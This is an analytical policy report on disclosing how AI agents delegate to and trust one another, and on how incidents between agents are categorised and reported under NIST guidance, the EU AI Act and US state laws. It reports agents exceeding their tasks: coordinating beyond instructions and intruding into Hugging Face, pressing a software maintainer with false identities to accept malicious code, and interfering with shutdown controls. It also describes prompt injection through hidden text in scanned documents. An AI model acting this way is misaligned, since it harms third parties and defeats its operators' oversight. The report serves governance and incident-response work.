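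The capability cards that agents show each other under A2A look more promising, because agents use them to decide where to send work. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the 14 fields in version 1.0.0 of the card, eight of them compulsory. The fields include the agent's name, description, skills and supported interfaces, but there is no dedicated field for sub-agents or for who may instruct the agent. Providers can choose to sign their cards, but a signature proves only who published the card and that nobody has altered it, so a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about what the agent does.

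A2A's designers left out agents' inner workings on purpose. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes the protocol's principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate using declared capabilities and exchanged data without exposing their reasoning, memory or tools. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) considers this attractive to companies because each can build its agents as it likes. But it leaves open how anyone would diagnose a coordination failure when a task's status is not enough to explain it. In the housing case, the contractor's task would have appeared as completed.

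Few such cards are public. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310. Organisations can also exchange cards through registries or set up the connection directly, so more cards may be in use.

Public registers of AI systems reach a wider audience. The AI Act provides for an EU database of stand-alone high-risk systems, and public authorities that use these systems must also register there. An applicant could learn from the database that the office uses AI to assess claims and who provides the system. The required entries do not include which agents may instruct or inform one another.

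### The closest existing instruments

The closest match to the office's record is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, or ACAP, which the World Economic Forum introduced in its May 2026 playbook. An organisation completes one for each deployment and updates it for as long as the agents run. Its seven sections cover:

- the agent's identity and scope
- the workflow, data and jurisdictions it operates in
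- its permissions and the actions that need a checkpoint
- the technical controls that enforce those limits
- test evidence, and the results needed before the agent gets more authority
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- sign-offs and dates for review

Several entries would apply directly to the benefits office. Each consequential action needs a named approver, and the organisation must state any limits on agents creating further agents. As in *Bounded Agents*, an agent called by another agent may use only permissions that both hold. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) explains that a system needs such a rule because a sub-agent may have different tools and memory from its caller, so delegation can widen authority. For instance, if the decision agent has no right to search address histories, it could still get the same information by asking a contractor's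 agent that does have that right.

But an ACAP is an internal document. The playbook suggests that an ACAP could one day "travel with the agent" across organisations, which would make it a disclosure to business partners, but the playbook includes no version for applicants or the public. None of the seven sections specifically covers which statements from other agents an agent may treat as fact, so the office could have completed an ACAP without noticing the contractor's influence. The playbook also says that a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent may work under conflicting limits, but offers no general way to resolve the conflict. It draws on workshops, working-group meetings and interviews, and reports no trial of whether organisations with an ACAP have fewer failures.

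Singapore has issued voluntary guidance. According to the World Economic Forum, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority and AI Verify Foundation, sets different expectations for different settings, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight. The Cyber Security Agency has also written an addendum on agentic AI to its guidelines for securing AI systems. Both could help an office decide what to record, but neither gives outsiders a right to see those records.

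Standards bodies are working on the narrower problem of how a system that receives a request can tell whom an agent is acting for. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard for exchanging access tokens, the credentials software presents when it requests data. A token can list the party now acting and, nested inside that entry, those that acted before it. The earlier names are for information only, and the receiving system must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, discussed delegation between agents in a 2025 white paper on agent identity.

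In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to *SentinelAgent* (2026), a proposal for securing delegation chains in federal agencies. *SentinelAgent* examines whether a citizen's intent survives as a request passes from agent to agent, and whether an auditor could reconstruct the whole chain. Identity standards would help with that reconstruction by supplying evidence of each action, but they would not show an outsider which chains the office allows.

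### Whether outsiders need to know who may instruct whom

Supporters of disclosure assume that outsiders cannot judge a system's risk without knowing how authority is distributed within it. The housing case and the World Economic Forum's warning that certified sub-agents can still jointly break an organisation's policies both support this assumption.

A regulator can also check a system's results without a trust-hierarchy disclosure. It could pick 500 refused claims at random, have experienced officers decide them again and count the errors. If 25 refusals were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%. This works well for common errors, and a regulator that could either sample claims or require disclosure, but not both, should probably sample. Sampling works less well for rare failures. A fault that affects one refusal in 2,000 would be absent from a sample of 500 about 78% of the time. Past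 refusals also can't show what would happen if an attacker corrupted the contractor's data next month.

A regulator would also need to know who may inform whom, since the contractor's agent could instruct nobody.

### When the declared pattern differs from the running one

A disclosure can mislead if the agents don't follow the hierarchy it describes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in *AI Agents Are Talking Are You Listening* that static inventories, like periodic audits, go out of date because organisations keep changing their agents. It proposes "agent interaction graphs" that map which agents communicate, what data flows between them and what each chain of agents can do as a whole.

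The office could not name in advance the agents chosen at run time. Under A2A, an agent can fetch an unfamiliar agent's card, read it and decide whether to send it work without human review. The office could still declare the rules for choosing such agents. It might use only agents from an approved register, use them only for wage checks, and never let them delegate further. These rules would limit the possible damage even though the office could not predict which agent would do the work. They would be easier to enforce against a contractor than against an unfamiliar agent. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources separates singular and federated governance from "open environments", and in an open environment the office may have no contract to rely on.

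Rules for choosing agents also depend on trustworthy cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues identify ten ways to manipulate a card, including unsupported accuracy figures that win the agent more work, and skills that look harmless separately but together give the agent more power. They then tested how well language models detect such attacks. When they inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, detection rates across nine models ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

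People would still need to check the best model's warnings. Suppose one card in 100 is malicious and the office checks 10,000. The model would catch 97 of the 100 malicious cards but also flag about 168 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 37% of its warnings would be correct. Staff could reasonably review all 265 flagged cards by hand. The three malicious cards the model missed would be harder to deal with, which is a reason to restrict permissions even when a card looks good.

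Undeclared channels are a greater problem. A disclosure based on OpenAI's instructions would have listed the agents as isolated, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board. The best available response is to compare the logs with the declared pattern automatically. Each time an agent delegates, software would check the sender, receiver, permission and chain length against the record, and then check the reply. In the housing case, the remark about a second adult would have failed at once, because the new record allows only three kinds of answer. Checking replies works only if the contractor's agent uses a fixed format, since software can't reliably check free text against a table.

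Such checks should be practical, since Laws and colleagues found that verifying every signature in their records took negligible time compared with running the language models. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* warns that an ordinary trace may not be enough to reconstruct which actions an agent took under a particular delegation, so each log entry needs a delegation identifier.

Software can't compare messages it doesn't log, and almost any shared storage can become a channel, even a comments field in the case file. The office should therefore list every place where more than one agent can write, and block or monitor any that it doesn't log. It could also report how many delegations fell outside the record. With 20,000 claims a year and three delegations per claim, a mismatch rate of 0.1% would give it 60 cases a year to explain. A report of no mismatches could mean excellent control or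 poor logging. The regulator could find out which by planting a few undeclared messages and checking whether the office reported them.

### A map for attackers

The full record could help a fraudster. It shows which payments are made without human review, so someone who knew the threshold was €2,000 could submit false claims for €1,990. Before the office changed its rules, the record would also have shown that anyone who corrupted the contractor's address data could get a claim refused.

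*JustAct* (2025), a framework for organisations that share data under their own policies, gives the example of a hospital that publishes the conditions under which it authorises certain tasks. A partner can then work out that a task is authorised and go ahead without involving the hospital each time. Any other observer can work this out too. However, another of the hospital's published rules reveals that three named people are its patients. A disclosure should therefore describe roles and classes of data, and leave out individual cases.

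Defenders of openness can point out that attackers already learn much of this by trial and error. Security engineers have long held that a system should remain safe even when attackers know how it works. That principle suits some entries better than others. An attacker gains little from knowing that the contractor's agent can never trigger a payment, provided the software enforces the rule. But the payment threshold protects the office only while fraudsters don't know it, because those who know it can easily stay below it. The office could publish the limits that hold even when everyone knows them, and give the thresholds and data sources only to the regulator.

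There is little evidence on whether disclosure helps defenders more than attackers overall. The benefit depends on regulators and partners reading the record and acting on it, while a single attentive attacker can do harm with it. Full publication is therefore hard to justify at present. Confidential filing is easier to justify, although a regulator that stored the records of hundreds of offices would become an attractive target.

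The office could instead keep the record and file only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. If the regulator asked for the record after an incident, it could use the fingerprint to check that the office had not rewritten the record. But the regulator could not tell from the fingerprints alone that forty offices depended on one contractor, so the office should also file the names of its suppliers.

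### Trade secrets

A contractor may object that the record would expose its business. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The contractor's prompts and its method of matching names to addresses could well qualify, and its list of data suppliers might. The fact that the decision agent can refuse a claim is much less likely to qualify, because the office has no competitors for housing support.

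Most of the disclosure concerns what passes between the two organisations: the data the contractor receives, the answers it may give and who else handles the data. The contractor can supply this without revealing how its agent works, much as A2A lets agents cooperate without exposing their internals. European data protection law already requires part of this disclosure. A company that processes personal data for an office needs the office's authorisation before it brings in another processor, so it can't lawfully hide the fact that another company's agent handles claimants' data for it.

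The applicant's right to an explanation can still conflict with the contractor's interest in secrecy. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a similar conflict in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company that withholds part of an explanation as a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests. The same procedure would suit a delegation chain. The contractor could ask to keep its data supplier's name out of the applicant's letter, but the authority or court would decide.

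## Categories for incidents that arise between agents

Even with an accurate trust-hierarchy disclosure, the benefits office could wrongly refuse a housing claim. It would then have to decide whether to report the event and how to describe it.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to an authority about a "qualifying" event. It distinguishes this from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Categories determine which events qualify and which questions the reporter must answer, and they let the authority count similar events later. If a form has a box for data breaches but none for cases where one agent believes another's error, the office filling it in may conclude that it has nothing to report.

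The category assigned to an event can also keep the public from learning about it. In Global Security Mag's *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a security vendor claims that OpenAI first classified an incident with its agents as model misalignment rather than a security incident, so the public learned of it only when researchers published their findings. The vendor has a commercial interest in treating such events as access problems, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

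### Harm, cause and mechanism

A scheme can sort incidents by their harm, their cause, or the mechanism linking the two. In the housing case, the harm was a wrongly refused benefit and the cause was two-year-old address data. The mechanism was that the decision agent accepted a claim it had not requested.

An incident's harm is usually easier to recognise than its cause or mechanism, because the victim feels it. But the same wrong refusal could come from a mistyped eligibility rule or a misread payslip, which need different repairs. The cause helps to decide who should respond. For example, the police should respond to a forgery, and the contractor to stale data. The mechanism helps an engineer see where to intervene, though finding it usually requires logs from more than one agent.

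In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If such harm is plausible but has not happened, the event is an "AI hazard". The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an incident, some of which concern the data, the model and the task. A reporter can therefore use the framework to describe the mechanism behind an event, but the event counts as an incident only if it led to harm.

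The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers cases from international news, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains. The monitor is useful for events that journalists notice, but they will rarely notice a single refused housing claim.

Workshop slides from In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, divide AI incidents by cause. They list unauthorised decisions, data drift and user error as "unintentional", and data poisoning and backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone builds into a model and can trigger later) as "intentional". NIST is considering a similar division for its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may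 cause harm.

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database comes closer to recording mechanisms. According to ITWeb, it has collected 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions and financial transactions, and agents interfering with shutdown controls. These categories describe what an agent did, which is more useful to an engineer than the size of the loss. But an "unauthorised transaction" might be one agent's mistake or the result of a request that had passed through four other agents, and the two would need different fixes.

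### The US definition of a control incident

The first official category created for misbehaving agents dates from 16 October 2026, when NIST, the US standards agency, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices and uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. ExecutiveGov attributes this wording to an executive order that requires federal agencies to use it in official communications.

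An event is an "SI control incident" if it meets all of these conditions:

- One or more SI agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agents to take them, which is what the agencies mean by "uninstructed".
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit.
- The operator imposed those measures to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

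The event may occur while an organisation is developing, evaluating or using the agents, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The definition of SI agents also covers systems with several sub-agents and software that orchestrates them, so the category can apply to a multiagent system.

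Because the US definition doesn't require harm, it can classify an event differently from the OECD's. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. According to Eurasia Review, agents took 19 unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Under the OECD's definitions, the attempt was a hazard. Under the US definition, it was probably a full control incident, because the agent had already gone beyond its task. If a network filter had stopped the agent from contacting the maintainer, "near miss" would fit better.

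Deciding what counts as "significant" takes a good deal of judgement. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could both follow the guidance and classify the same event differently. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), sets a higher bar for "loss of control", which it defines as a failure of human oversight that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The institute's test would be hard to classify as loss of control under that definition.

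Earlier American work treated AI mainly as the target of an attack. A CISA exercise described by SecurityWeek covered events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems and information connected to it. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists AI as both a victim and a "deceiver", for example when an attacker uses it to make phishing more convincing. In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the problem. NIST, NSA and CISA note that the resulting event may be unrelated to computer security, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery.

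Two organizations can report the same event under different categories. The Hugging Face intrusion was a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents had left their assigned task, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose systems they entered. Unless the two reports share an identifier, an authority might count the intrusion twice or fail to connect OpenAI's account of the agents with Hugging Face's account of the damage.

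### What "uninstructed" leaves out

Prompt injection and backdoors fall outside the new category because, in the agencies' terms, an adversary has instructed the agent. If a scanned tenancy agreement contains hidden instructions to mark the rent as verified and the document-reading agent obeys them, its action is "instructed", even though the office never wanted it. The separation helps investigators decide where to look. After an injection, they should look for an attacker and how the text arrived, whereas after an uninstructed action they should look at the agent's training, task and controls.

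It is harder to decide whether an action was instructed when the instruction comes from another agent. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion accepted assignments from a peer that was neither their operator nor controlled by an outside attacker, so their actions were still uninstructed. If an attacker had injected the first assignment, every agent that acted on it would have been indirectly following the attacker, even though the later agents might have received exactly the same messages. An injected agent might also do what the attacker wanted and then go further on its own. The guidance says only that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room to classify the later actions separately.

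Critics from two security companies have objected to this exclusion. An expert at BeyondTrust, an identity security vendor, discussed it in a BleepingComputer article that the company sponsored. According to Lebanon24's Arabic summary, *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, the article describes the distinction as hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown when the incident occurs. Investigators then have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, so the article recommends first asking whose credentials the agent used.

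Strictly, the definition depends on who directed the agent, not on what the agent intended. Evidence that someone directed it is sometimes easy to find, such as hidden text in a scan. Showing that nobody did is much harder. Investigators would have to search everything the agent read, including messages from other companies' agents, and ruling out a backdoor could mean examining how a supplier trained the model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from a NIST workshop that incidents are also difficult to reproduce. An organisation that had to report within days would often have to guess whether anyone had directed the agent.

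Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects mainly on behalf of the victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he points out that about half of the incidents four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and that none of the named victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The document is mainly for those who train or evaluate agents, though the agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers. Parnes also notes that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but omits the credentials a deployed agent uses to act.

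Both companies would benefit if customers worried more about agents' credentials. The companies are right that credentials are available early, but they would have explained little in the housing case, where nobody had misused one. The gaps in the definition may also matter, even though it is voluntary. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, writing in the National Law Review, expects the new terms to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits.

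### Lists of multiagent failures

Researchers have published several lists of the ways in which groups of agents fail. Gradient's study of governed multiagent systems has six:

- One agent's unreliable output sets off errors in others.
- Agents misunderstand one another or lose information in their messages.
- Agents built on similar models fail in the same way at the same time.
- Agents conform to one another's views and reinforce a mistake.
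- An agent misjudges what another knows or intends.
- Agents with different goals produce a bad result together, although each acts sensibly for itself.

The list describes the housing error well but has no entry for an attack. A 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond and colleagues sorts failures by the agents' aims. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. The report treats security as a risk factor that can contribute to any of these failures, so it has no separate class for a planted message.

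Cemri and colleagues (2025) used records of real runs to identify 14 failure modes, which they grouped into poor design, misalignment between agents and weak checking of the result. They studied why systems fail to finish their tasks, so a system that finished its task but harmed an outsider would hardly appear in their results.

Each of these lists would need changes to serve as a reporting form, and the 193 threats that Nguyen and colleagues compiled are too many to choose from. The following five categories are illustrative, and no authority has adopted them.

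| Category | Example in the benefits office | Evidence a reporter would need |
|---|---|---|
| A planted message obeyed by a second agent | Hidden text in a scan makes the document-reading agent write "rent verified, skip checks", and the decision agent skips them | The original document and the message between the agents |
| Authority that grew in delegation | The intake agent, which may not change bank details, gets the payment agent to change them | Both agents' permissions and the record of the request |
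| A false belief that spread | The contractor's remark about a second adult becomes the reason for a refusal | The origin of the claim and a list of the agents that relied on it |
| Coordination nobody instructed | Agents on separate cases use a comments field to agree which claims to call routine | The shared messages and the operator's instructions |
| Harm although every agent kept its limits | Four agents each hold a claim for the permitted ten days, and after 40 days the tenant can't pay the rent | Each agent's limits, its log and evidence of the harm |

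The categories overlap. Every agent in the housing case also stayed within its limits, so a reporter could put the case in the last row as easily as in the third. A workable form would let the reporter tick more than one category and reserve the last for events that fit nowhere else. The last category is less precise than the others because it combines a kind of outcome with the absence of a breach, but without it the form would omit some of the most damaging events.

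### How the schemes classify hard cases

Suppose a fraudster sends the benefits office a forged tenancy agreement that overstates the rent by €400 a month and includes the hidden text described above, and the office pays too much as a result. The harm is a loss of public money, and the cause is an attack. This is not a control incident, because an adversary directed the agents. The mechanism is a planted message that a second agent obeyed.

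Now suppose the fraudster forges the amount without adding hidden text. The document-reading agent reads the page correctly, and the decision agent applies the rules correctly. This case also falls outside the US category, but here the reason is that nobody instructed an agent to do anything improper and no agent broke a limit. The fraudster and the harm are the same as before, but the harm now results from a false belief that spread between the agents. A filter for hidden instructions would stop the first forgery but miss this one, which the office could catch by confirming the rent with the landlord.

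German petrol stations are a harder case because it is not clear that anything went wrong. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) write in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that prices rose without explicit coordination when pricing algorithms in the fuel market began reacting to each other. In the best-known study of the market, the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu had no list of the stations that used such software, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In their 2020 working paper, profit margins in areas with two stations did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase appeared about a year after adoption.

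One explanation is that the software learned not to compete. Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day, and one cuts its price by a cent. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, few drivers switch, and each station loses about €50 a day. After enough such losses, the software may stop cutting prices. The economists could not inspect the algorithms, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

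Drivers paid more, but higher prices do not fit easily into the OECD's list of harms unless they break a law or count as harm to property or communities. The case would not count as an attack or a malfunction under a scheme based on cause, since the software did what its owners bought it for. The US category would not apply either. Under a scheme based on mechanism, the case would be classified as coordination that nobody instructed. Unlike the other systems in this report, the stations' software reacted to public prices and exchanged no messages, so a record of delegations would have been empty.

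The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how an incident's classification can change long after the event. Automated trading systems reacted to one another, and almost a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes, according to Fernández Ashman and colleagues. Most of it soon returned. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators explained that a fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

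Fast trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume. For example, if this reselling raised the volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program would raise its sales from 900 to 1,800, even though no new long-term buyers had appeared. In one 14-second period, the fast firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading then let prices steady.

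On this account, the program and the trading firms' systems all did what their owners wanted, so the crash belongs under harm that occurred although every agent stayed within its limits. But in 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same market on that day and others. He had placed large orders he meant to cancel, which gave other traders a false impression of supply. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. If they mattered, the event was partly an attack and partly a false belief that spread, and the regulators could not have reported that in 2010.

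The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest control incident of the group. It would be hard to classify by cause, because several causes contributed. The tests were faulty and the agents' isolation failed. OpenAI's researchers also attributed the behaviour to training that had rewarded it, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Lebanon24 cites. By mechanism, the incident involved both coordination that nobody had instructed and the spread of a false belief.

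| Case | Harm | Cause | SI control incident? | Illustrative category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused housing claim | Benefit wrongly withheld | Stale data | No; agents kept their limits | False belief that spread |
| Forged agreement with hidden text | Public money lost | Attack | No; an adversary directed the agents | Planted message |
| Fuel pricing | Higher prices | No fault identified | No; software did its task | Uninstructed coordination |
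| Flash Crash | Investors' losses | Large automated sale; perhaps also manipulation | No; programs did their task | Harm within limits; perhaps also a false belief |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Break-in at another company | Training, faulty tests and failed isolation | Yes | Uninstructed coordination; false belief |

The fuel and trading systems were not SI agents as the US agencies describe them, so their entries show how the same behavior would be classified if SI agents did it. Only one of the five cases would then be a control incident. That is reasonable for a definition written for agents that escape their limits, but a government that adopted it as its only category for agents would learn little about how agents mislead one another.

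### Are separate categories worth having?

The case for separate categories is stronger if existing ones lose information. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents for assuming that one system and one occurrence cause each incident. Their example is a cyberattack, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attacker split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. A form that covers one occurrence at a time would record only a series of apparently harmless tasks.

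A scheme could recover much of this loss without new categories. The OECD's definition already covers incidents that involve several systems or a series of events. A reporting form could also include fields for whether more than one AI system contributed and, if so, who supplied each. Suppose forty benefits offices use the same contractor, and each wrongly refuses three claims a year because of the contractor's data. An office with 6,000 refusals would see an error rate of 0.05% and probably ignore it. An authority that received all 120 reports could find the contractor by searching for its name, whatever category the offices had chosen. But the offices would have to report the refusals, and a category for false beliefs would help by making clear that such events qualify.

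The extra information is less certain to prevent a repetition. Repairs depend on the mechanism, as the two forgeries show, and aviation authorities have collected reports of near misses since the 1970s for this reason. By 1 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had described further network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test design, which other evaluators could copy. But nobody needed a category to learn from that case, because the institute had published a detailed account.

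Categories can separate incidents that have the same lesson. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines in Anthropic's incidents connected to the live internet, while the models were told they were in an offline simulation. OpenAI's agents also reached a network the company had meant to isolate them from. "Uninstructed coordination" would describe only OpenAI's case, but the lesson of both is that anyone running such a test should check the isolation first.

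Eurasia Review proposes a short record that would preserve such details. It would include the agent's original assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond that assignment, the evidence for the classification, how the incident was detected and contained, any effect on third parties and the conditions for resuming work. It would also separate what investigators observed from their theories about what the agent intended. For failures between agents, the record should add the messages they exchanged and the operator of each agent. A regulator could use these facts to change an event's category later without asking the company to investigate again.

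The weakest part of the case is the assumption that reporters can identify the right category in time. Trained people can do it with complete records. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, and reported a value of 0.88. If annotators would agree on 20% of cases by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 0.2 + 0.88 × 0.8, or about 90%. But those annotators had the whole record of each run, while the benefits office has only its own side of the exchange with the contractor, and its staff may never have classified an incident before.

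Some organisations also learn of incidents late. TechRadar reports that Anthropic took 72 days to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Anyone who must choose a category immediately when reporting an incident will tend to choose the most familiar one, so the authority's statistics will show mostly familiar problems.

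An initial report should therefore rely on facts available early: the harm, the agents involved, the credentials they used and the messages already found. "Cause unknown" should be an acceptable answer. The reporter could name a provisional mechanism, state the evidence for it and correct it after an investigation. Correcting reports later would delay reliable statistics, and it would work only if the evidence still existed when investigators needed it. Parnes gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping audit logs, and that period would have ended before Google confirmed its incident. The office and its contractor would have to agree in advance to keep their messages longer. Because those messages include claimants' wages and addresses, the agreement should also set a date for deleting them.

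## What existing incident-reporting rules would catch

In late 2026, the benefits office probably doesn't have to report what happened to the housing claim. The reporting laws already in force mostly cover developers of the most capable models and companies accountable to investors. The European reporting duty that fits the office best will have no practical effect until December 2027.

### Five rules compared

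That duty is Article 73 of the AI Act. The provider of a high-risk system must report any "serious incident" to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. A deployer that discovers one must tell both the provider and the authority. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

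- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. On a plain reading, Article 73 therefore covers no systems before December 2027.

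Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider has 2 to 15 days to file its first report, depending on the harm. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

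California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and losing control of a model, but these count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027.

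The US securities rule is older and not specific to AI. It requires public companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | One of the four serious harms | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
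| EU AI Act, Article 55 (fines possible since August 2026) | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
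| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | State office for AI oversight | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US securities rule | Public company | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Four business days after deciding it is material | Investors, through a public filing | Depends on the enforcement case |

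All of these deadlines start only after the company notices the incident and, under some of the rules, decides how serious it is. The EU code allows only two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, although FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* presents New York's 72 hours as more demanding than anything European developers face at home. The penalties differ more than the deadlines. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion risks a penalty of up to €300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. If the benefits office were itself the provider, it might not face a fine, because each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

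Such laws have spread recently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the EU, with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The United States still has no general federal reporting duty. A Reuters explainer of 16 September 2026, carried by CNA, describes a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before anyone is harmed. A separate Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. Both were pending at that date. Senator Edward Markey introduced a third bill that month, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. ExecutiveGov says it would create a five-member federal body to investigate major incidents, with no regulatory role.

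American developers have only voluntary guidance for incidents that fall outside all these laws. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October the agencies asked organisations to share control incidents (significant actions that agents take without instruction and that breach the operator's controls) and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The agencies also asked organisations to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

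### The refused housing claim under each rule

Suppose the woman's claim fails in January 2028, after Article 73 has begun to matter. She appeals, and a case officer traces the refusal to the contractor's remark about a second adult.

The event could well count as a malfunction. Hunton, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples. It is harder to show that the harm qualifies. Nobody died, and a missed rent payment is unlikely to be "serious harm to property". The best argument concerns fundamental rights. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. If someone loses a benefit because the office relied on two-year-old address data, that might therefore breach a duty that protects fundamental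 rights. The office could reply that it made an ordinary clerical error and has corrected it.

If the argument succeeds, the provider should report the incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. If the provider is the company that sold the agents, the office has to alert that company. The contractor that supplied the false fact would not have to report the incident unless it was also the provider of a high-risk system.

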